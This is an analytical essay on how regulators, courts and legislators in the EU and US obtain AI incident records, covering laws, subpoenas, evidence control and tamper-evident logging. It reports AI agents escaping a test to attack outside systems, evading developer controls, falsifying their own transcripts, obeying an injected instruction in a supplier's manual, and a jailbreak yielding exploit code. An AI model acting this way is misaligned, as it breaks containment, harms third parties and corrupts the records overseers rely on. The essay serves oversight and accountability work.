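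The act may not cover some of these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that specialists think this exemption covers the recent incidents. A Commission official disagreed and said the act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

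If the exemption covers OpenAI's unreleased research model, the Commission's legal claim is weakest for the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation the act requires and for "any additional information" it needs to assess the developer's compliance. That wording is broad enough to cover transcripts. But the purpose of the request has to be assessing compliance, so the police could not use Article 91 to find out who had attacked the hospital.

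The Commission first used this power in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set of requests to developers about the safety and security of their models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on the 26th.

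According to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". That title raises some doubt about whether they were binding. Mondaq explains that, for certain other AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 91* makes no such distinction and states that the developer "shall supply the information requested". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that developers who fail to respond face fines. The act caps these at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ignoring the letter would therefore be a considerable risk for a developer, despite its title.

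The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and wanted information on security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The August letters covered the same subjects, so the reports may describe the same requests. At that point the Commission had not found any breach of the act.

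Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives two grounds for this: the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, but a developer that then refuses access can be fined, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*.

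*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission demand a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also inspect and change the state of the system while using the model. If the regulation covers models that were never released, such as OpenAI's research model, the Commission could on paper order OpenAI to decrypt that model and let experts run it, which METR could not do.

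The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could learn what the testers were looking for and prepare its answers. But without those logs, the developer would have no record to compare with the Commission's, so the Commission would need to keep a careful one. In July the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic over how to test its Mythos model without letting the company collect sensitive information, according to Swissinfo.

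Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with that developer or another over at least the previous 12 months. This would count against a company such as Irregular, whose customers are the developers, and perhaps against METR. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because few other people have the necessary experience. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

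In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the act.

### Logs from high-risk systems

The AI Act's clearest rules on keeping logs apply to high-risk systems, a separate category defined mainly by how they are used. These systems must be able to record events automatically (Article 12). Their developers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26), unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

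These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 sets a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and the European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for it.

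Even when the logging rules apply, they may not preserve the most useful evidence. If someone used a general-purpose coding agent to attack a hospital, the agent's developer could delete the transcript after 30 days, because the agent probably would not be classed as high-risk. The hospital, meanwhile, would have to keep six months of logs from the software it uses to triage emergency patients, which probably would be high-risk.

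### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act lists four kinds of incident:

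- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

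Suppose one patient died because of the diverted ambulances. If the agent had escaped from its developer's control, the developer would have to report the death. If a customer had ordered the attack, the developer might not have to, because nobody had lost control of the model and the harm was too small to count as catastrophic. The developer may therefore have to find the cause of the incident before it knows whether it must report the death. It would not have to report a theft of model weights until somebody was hurt.

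The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, but it might fall under the fourth category. OpenAI's agents evaded its controls, and some falsified their own transcripts, in a test not designed to provoke deception. The company could still argue that the episode did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not have to include transcripts or logs. The state cannot release the reports in response to public records requests, though officials may share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. SB 53 also requires developers to keep, for five years, unredacted copies of the safety documents they publish in redacted form. It does not require them to keep customers' prompts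 or give the emergency office a right to inspect or run a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers have to submit a brief description of the incident, as in California, but do not have to attach the underlying logs.

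Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit could reveal that a developer's monitoring misses incidents or that it deletes records too soon. But auditors who arrive a year after an attack will find only the evidence the developer has kept, and they may be checking its general procedures rather than investigating a particular case.

### What the FTC and Congress asked for

American investigators mostly depend on older powers to get the records themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it can issue without a judge's approval.

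The FTC confirmed the demands but did not publish them. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials to that list and says the FTC also plans to seek testimony from top executives. These requests fit a case about whether the companies misled consumers. Documents on safety incidents could include transcripts, but neither article mentions transcripts or reports that the companies have handed anything over.

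The FTC also plans to send demands to third parties. If those third parties include hosting companies or contract evaluators, the FTC could obtain records that the developers do not control. A company that receives a demand can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow it. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

Congress has relied on letters so far. Some House members asked OpenAI to provide, by 24 August, its internal incident logs from the Hugging Face attack. The company provided some of them on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, told the company that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access did not amount to public release.

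On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He asked why testing had continued after OpenAI detected the agents' behaviour, and for every case since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley also requested records of OpenAI's policies, procedures and handling of such activity.

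Senator Hawley complained in his letter that METR's investigators could not query the research model and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to assess its models' risks. OpenAI's spokesman responded to the senators' inquiries by pointing to the detailed report the company had already published, Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. This statement to the press does not show whether OpenAI later gave Hawley the records.

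A letter puts political pressure on a company but does not legally compel it to reply. To force OpenAI to produce the missing logs, the senators would need a subpoena, either approved by a vote of a committee with subpoena power or issued by a chair whom the rules allow to do so. They might then need to go to court to enforce it. The partial and late response to the House suggests that letters alone will not produce a complete set of records.

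### Warrants, lawsuits and preservation demands

Police investigating the hospital attack have stronger legal powers. The Stored Communications Act lets American government investigators send a provider a preservation request without a judge's approval. The provider must then keep the records it already has for 90 days, and investigators can extend this for another 90. The request gives investigators time to obtain a warrant but does not let them read the records. They would have to send the request to the right company before the records' normal deletion date.

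| Tool | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from a member of Congress | Any member | The company can refuse |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee with subpoena power | Going to court to enforce it can take months |
| FTC civil investigative demand | The FTC | Only a court can enforce it |
| Preservation request | Government investigators | It covers only records that still exist |
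| Search warrant | Police and prosecutors | A judge must find probable cause |
| Civil discovery | Parties to a lawsuit | Somebody has to sue, and the records must be relevant and proportionate to the case |

With a warrant, the police could obtain the prompts and outputs from a suspected customer's account. The hospital probably could not get them by serving the developer with a civil subpoena. The Stored Communications Act generally bars covered providers from giving the contents of a customer's communications to private parties, and it has no exception for civil subpoenas. The hospital could still ask the developer for account details, or demand the messages from the attacker if it knew who that was.

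If the developer's own agent attacked the hospital, the developer would be the defendant and there might be no customer whose privacy the act protected. The hospital could then use discovery to request the transcripts, engineers' emails and the results of earlier tests. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence even if nobody has asked it to. A court can penalise a company that fails to preserve electronic records. It can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume the lost records were unfavourable to the company, only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

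State governments can also use discovery. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October. If their case proceeds, they may get internal records that neither California's incident reports nor Hawley's letter would have produced.

### Secrets, lawyers and borders

A developer will often object that the records contain trade secrets. Weights, training data and safety methods are valuable to competitors, and attackers may also learn from detailed transcripts. Courts usually let only named lawyers and experts see the most sensitive material.

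The Commission's regulation similarly lets an accused developer have outside lawyers and technical experts examine the unredacted file under confidentiality terms. The developer itself receives a redacted version of the documents cited against it. This protects the secrets of any rival that supplied evidence. The victim and the public have no right under these rules to see the file.

Lawyers can also make an investigation harder to examine. After a serious incident, a company often has its lawyers hire the forensic specialists, then claims that the specialists' report is privileged because it was prepared for legal advice or litigation. In 2020 a federal court rejected this claim for a report on a data breach at Capital One, because the bank already had a contract with the forensic firm for such work and would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

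Legal privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a developer can't protect a transcript by giving a copy to its lawyers. It may still be able to withhold the lawyers' analysis. That would be a serious loss when the transcripts run to millions of tokens, because an outsider would have to repeat much of the work from the raw records.

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider generally has to produce data it controls even if the server is in another country. The Act would help American police if a US developer stored its logs in Ireland, but not if the hospital's attacker had rented a server from a foreign firm with no American business. The police would then usually have to ask that country's authorities for help, and the firm might delete its records before the authorities acted.

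The EU faces the same difficulty with foreign developers. It requires those that make general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, to whom the Commission can send requests. A company that wants European customers has good reason to answer, but one that has never offered its model in Europe has much less, and the rules may not cover it at all, even if somebody uses its model to attack a European hospital.

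### The ChatGPT logs

The copyright case between the New York Times and OpenAI shows how a court order can protect evidence but reduce the privacy of millions of people. The newspaper sued in December 2023. It and other news publishers later argued that OpenAI was deleting chats that could show users getting around their paywalls. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

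OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, so the order required it to keep conversations that users believed they had erased. The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts and to most customers who used the models through their own software. According to OpenAI, it did not affect customers with ChatGPT Enterprise or zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

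In October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats, with effect from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

The dispute then moved from preserving the logs to handing them over. The publishers had asked for 120 million chats, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample, arguing that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search it for relevant conversations instead. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. He accepted that users had a privacy interest but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order protected it adequately.

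Removing names does not make every conversation anonymous, because people describe their illnesses, employers and families in the chats. But the publishers reasonably objected to OpenAI's alternative, because they would have seen only the evidence that OpenAI's searches returned. METR had a similar problem with the first transcripts OpenAI selected for it.

If somebody had attacked the hospital in the summer of 2025 through an ordinary customer account at OpenAI, Wang's order would have saved the transcript by accident. A preservation request for that one account would have saved it without keeping everyone else's chats, but the police can't name an account until they have some idea who used it. They could ask the developer to keep all its records from Saturday night while they looked for the account. That would affect many innocent customers for a few months rather than all of them indefinitely.

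## Whether holding evidence gives power over the response

The publishers suing OpenAI did not want the company to choose their evidence. Governments are in a similar position after a frontier AI incident. A developer, tester or intelligence agency that decides what officials can learn about the incident may also influence how they respond.

### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that evidence brings power has four steps:

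1. Governments act on findings about what happened and why.
2. Findings depend on evidence.
3. Whoever controls the evidence chooses how much of it to examine, what to release and who interprets it.
4. That institution therefore influences which remedies look justified and which body gets the authority to apply them.

Suppose the hospital's agent obeyed a message planted in the supplier's online manual. If the developer releases only Saturday's transcript, the supplier's carelessness with its website looks like the main cause, and the health ministry might tighten the rules for hospital suppliers. If the developer also releases training records showing that the model had often obeyed such messages, stricter testing of models would look more sensible. The developer could therefore get the response that suits it better without lying, by choosing which records to release.

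The claim that governments act on findings is the most doubtful. Officials also respond to rivalry with other countries, public anger and the advice of people they trust. They sometimes act before anyone has established what happened, or do nothing after reading a well-supported finding.

The conclusion is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what a government would have done if someone else had held the evidence. Most claims about this kind of influence are therefore inferred from the timing and content of a decision.

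### Access, expertise and tools

An institution can influence the response by setting the terms on which others see its evidence. OpenAI, for example, excluded its models' training from METR's investigation. METR's findings therefore support better-designed tests and closer monitoring, but cannot show whether OpenAI should also change how it trains its models. No public evidence shows that a government chose a milder rule because of that gap, so its effect on policy is a guess. But officials will find it hard to justify a remedy for a cause that outsiders could not look for.

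An institution may also have influence because it supplies the only people or tools that can make sense of the evidence. Hugging Face had this problem when commercial models refused to analyse its logs, and governments may have it too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of a dispute with the US government, Anthropic promised to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators. It also offered the evaluators computing power, along with tests and tools that officials could use across the industry. The evaluators will probably learn more with this help, but they may come to rely on the company's staff to explain the results.

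Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for judging jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

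Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. If they adopt this scale, the companies will have helped write the test for whether a complaint about their own models is serious. The criteria are reasonable, and a government could write its own, but an official who has to decide over a weekend will probably use whatever scale already exists.

### The finding that triggers a legal power

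Whoever makes the finding that the law requires before a government can stop a model has the most direct influence over the response. Two American proposals would give this job to different bodies.

Anthropic drafted one of them, and Politico revealed the details in October 2026. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of very serious harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would determine whether such a risk existed. Only Commerce could then bring a case, and only a federal judge in Washington could stop the model.

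The other proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that developers would have 15 days to report an incident, and that defying an emergency order could cost them up to $20 million a day.

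| | Anthropic's proposal | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that would justify stopping a model | $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to at least 50 people | "Catastrophic harm" |
| Who assesses the evidence | Evaluators under the Commerce Department | Homeland Security, consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Who orders the model to stop | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

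Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluators would have great influence. If they found no imminent risk, Commerce would presumably have no case, and an agency with contrary evidence could not go to court itself. Truthout adds that AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries, which would create a conflict of interest. But a judge would probably want to see the evidence and hear the developer's objections, so a poorly supported finding might fail.

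The Kill Switch Act would allow a faster response, since the Secretary would issue the order without first persuading a judge. It would also let secret intelligence influence the decision directly, through the Director of National Intelligence. A developer might then have to obey an order based partly on evidence it could not read.

Under either proposal, officials would need the developer's records. The Kill Switch Act would apply to a "loss-of-control scenario", which NDTV's *AI 'Kill Switch' Bill Floated by US House Lawmakers* describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. Usually only the developer's instructions and transcripts can show what the developer intended. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued in July that the model in the Hugging Face attack had apparently been "directed to do something, and then did it", according to Reason's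 *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). METR's findings were later evidence against this, but when Thierer spoke, only OpenAI had the transcripts needed to correct him.

Thierer also doubted that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and feared that companies would do only the minimum the rules required. His doubt about speed is reasonable, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week before anyone knew whose they were. An official who wanted to stop the model in time would not have known which company to call.

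Neither proposal would clearly have covered that attack. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Anthropic's proposal would have applied only if the evaluators had concluded that something far worse than the actual damage was imminent. OpenAI would have had most of the facts needed to argue whether the attack met either definition.

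Anthropic's proposal would also have made it much harder for the government to act against the company as it had in June. Anthropic says the bill reflects policies it has advocated since that month. That does not make the bill bad, but the choice of evaluators and courts is not a neutral technical matter. By late November the Kill Switch Act was still in a House committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

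### What OpenAI gained from its records

OpenAI's clearest gain from holding the evidence was time. It waited a month after discovering the Medicare intrusion to tell Services Australia, and it apparently never told RubyGems about the attack there. It also gave the first public explanation of what its agents had been trying to do at Hugging Face, five weeks before METR published a different one.

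OpenAI's control of the records did not protect it from a response. By the end of October, the FTC, a Senate subcommittee chair and eight state attorneys general were pursuing the company. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, before METR had read any transcripts. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and shelved a planned release. The company made those decisions itself, so they don't show that anyone had taken control from it, but they were major sacrifices in response to what its own monitoring and tests had found.

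Australia is the best evidence that holding the forensic records does not always give a developer control over the government's response. Almost everything the public knows about the Medicare intrusion came from OpenAI, which decided what to disclose and when. The government still accepted a recommendation for compulsory reporting, which would take away some of the discretion OpenAI had just used. OpenAI's account may have influenced the details of the review, but it did not lead ministers to leave reporting to developers.

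Evidence can also expose its holder to liability. OpenAI's own search uncovered the Medicare intrusion and led to a parliamentary hearing. A less careful company might never have looked. The threat of liability limits a developer's power when damaging records exist and somebody can demand them, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep fewer records and search them less thoroughly. A developer that does so also loses the ability to prove its innocence, though most companies may find that risk acceptable.

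Victims and outsiders can break a developer's monopoly on the evidence. Hugging Face, Transluce and the researchers who exposed the RubyGems attack all published evidence of activity that OpenAI had not yet disclosed. But their evidence mostly showed what the agents did, while OpenAI still had nearly all of the agents' written reasoning and every training record.

These cases suggest that OpenAI's control of its records had little effect on whether governments responded, but that it delayed some responses and may have influenced what officials thought had caused the incidents. The delays are documented, but the effect on officials' beliefs is an inference, because neither OpenAI's dealings with governments nor the governments' internal advice is fully public.

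### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Anthropic knew far more about them than the government did. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners, who used it for cyber defence.

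At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. It could not reliably check customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

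The letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It later identified the source as a report from Amazon. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

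Anthropic tested other models on the same problems and reported that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get elsewhere. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests, and the government does not appear to have published the Amazon report or any technical finding of its own. The public can therefore read the company's fairly detailed defence but has seen very little of the case against it.

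The government said little more when it ended the restrictions. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). "Alignment" could mean a technical repair, a political understanding or both.

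Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also said researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that good, the technical case for the order looks weaker. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and CAISI may have had reservations that the company left out.

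The government had other disagreements with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled it a "supply chain risk". MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic had filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the government should be able to block dangerous models but that this decision had not followed a clear, rules-based process.

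These facts make a political motive plausible but do not prove one. Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its own cloud service, and a warning from Amazon's researchers was a reason to ask urgent questions even if the jailbreak turned out to be minor. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not publish. A hasty but honest mistake about a new and powerful model would explain the public evidence about as well as retaliation would.

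Whatever the motive, Anthropic's superior evidence did not prevent the order or get it lifted immediately, and most customers could not use the models for more than two weeks. Anthropic's tests may have helped persuade officials, but it is impossible to separate their effect from that of the new filter and the company's concessions.

Those concessions gave the government more evidence. Anthropic promised designated officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and copies of its threat intelligence reports before publication. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the wider promises came after the order, which suggests that a government can justify its power with evidence and also use that power to get more.

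### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. If holding evidence gives power, the intelligence agencies could seem to have gained this role because of their secret knowledge. They collect information on foreign models, and the NSA had joined a public accusation against Chinese AI firms the month before.

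The public record better supports the simpler explanation that the president chose someone he trusted. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and then led federal prosecutors in Manhattan. He has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He had led the intelligence agencies for only two months, since taking his oath on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the previous holder of the informal title of AI czar, was a venture capitalist.

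The choice of the other leaders supports the same conclusion. Trump named FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. That office would have little forensic evidence about AI incidents. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, although CAISI tests models there and the department had issued the Fable 5 order. Trump's announcement cited no finding about any incident and emphasised American leadership in AI. A classified briefing may still have influenced him, so the conclusion that he based his choice on the person rather than the evidence is an inference.

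Trump had also shown that findings alone would not persuade him to regulate. In September, after METR had described hundreds of agents attacking an outside company, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Earlier, he had postponed an order on AI after speaking with Sacks and the heads of Meta and xAI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. He said he did not want to risk America's lead over China. The timing does not prove those conversations changed his mind, but none of the three needed an incident's records to speak with him.

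The force seems to have few powers of its own. Under its charter, it must review AI risks and the government's existing systems for reporting breaches, then recommend ways to improve the response using existing legal powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its leaders have more power through their ordinary jobs. Ferguson's agency, for example, can send companies civil investigative demands independently of the force. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorised the force's strategy, Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

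The force formally adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber and infrastructure risks, biological risks, and the control and accountability of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, likewise reported on 19 October that the force was focusing on existing law.

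Its leaders had already taken up one incident, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help those affected, fix its systems and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He appears to describe a firm instruction, not a formal legal order. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill might obey it anyway, particularly one that had lost two models for more than two weeks in June.

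The force may eventually get much better evidence than it started with. Stan reports that Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and Clayton said the force was considering making such reports compulsory. Kupor wants officials to be able to check companies' safety claims independently. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said "we're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves.

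If the force gets these reports, Clayton will have access to both developers' accounts of incidents and the intelligence agencies' secret evidence. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would also have to consult him before ordering a model to stop. He would then have considerable influence over the finding that triggers this power, but he would have much of the evidence because the president had already put him in charge.

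## Ways to share custody and access

Clayton's force may soon receive compulsory reports of AI incidents, and officials will also want to know whether anyone has altered the underlying records. A developer can make later changes to a record detectable as soon as the record exists, before anyone suspects an incident or disputes what the record means.

### Making later changes visible

The usual tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short digital fingerprint. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in a transcript produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint as the first.

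In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value such as zero.

A toy version with two-digit fingerprints shows the effect. Computers store every record as a number, and in this example three records from the hospital attack have the numbers 12, 45 and 30. Each fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of the record's number and 7 times the previous fingerprint. The final column shows what happens if someone later changes the second record from 45 to 46.

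| Record | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the supplier's manual | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The agent asks to stop a laboratory server | 12 × 7 + 45 = 129 | 29 | 30 |
| The server reports that it has stopped | 29 × 7 + 30 = 233 | 33 | 40 |

Nobody touched the third record, but its fingerprint is now 40 instead of 33. The toy rule is too weak for real use, because a forger could also change the third record from 30 to 23 and restore the fingerprint to 33. With SHA-256, finding such a replacement would take more computing power than anyone has.

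A developer that controls the whole chain could still edit one record and recalculate every later fingerprint. To prevent this, it can send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every hour. If the developer had deposited 33 on Saturday night and gave the police a chain ending in 40 on Tuesday, they would know that something had changed. One deposit covers every earlier record, and the outside body cannot work out the contents from it. (Someone could guess a very short record, such as "stop", by fingerprinting likely words until one matched, so a careful system adds a long random number to each record first.)

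If OpenAI had deposited a fingerprint when it copied the agents' message board on 20 July, METR's investigators could have confirmed that nobody had altered the copy before they received it. The fingerprint could not have shown that the copy was complete when OpenAI made it.

A chain also cannot show that a record was true when it was logged. OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. If an agent does this before the logging software calculates a fingerprint, the chain will preserve the false version. Developers can reduce this risk by calculating fingerprints as the text leaves the model, on a separate system that the agent cannot reach. Investigators would still want a second log from another party, such as the hosting company, to check for events missing from the first.

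A developer can maintain a hash chain and still delete the full text of its records after 30 days, as long as the chain contains a fingerprint of each record instead of the text. If a transcript later turns up on an attacker's server, as in the OALABS case, investigators could use the fingerprints to check whether anyone had edited it. The same method could work for customers with zero data retention. An honest customer could keep its own transcripts and later prove they were genuine, but an attacker would have little reason to keep any.

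### Copies under a shared key

A fingerprint cannot restore a deleted transcript, so a developer could leave an encrypted copy with a third party, such as a court-approved archive. The developer, the archive and an investigation board could each hold one part of the key, and any two parts would open the file. The board would need either the developer or the archive to agree before it could read the records, so the developer could not block access on its own.

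The key holders would agree on the conditions in advance. For example, the archive might release its part of the key only after the board opened a case or a judge ordered the release, and destroy the copy after 90 days if neither happened.

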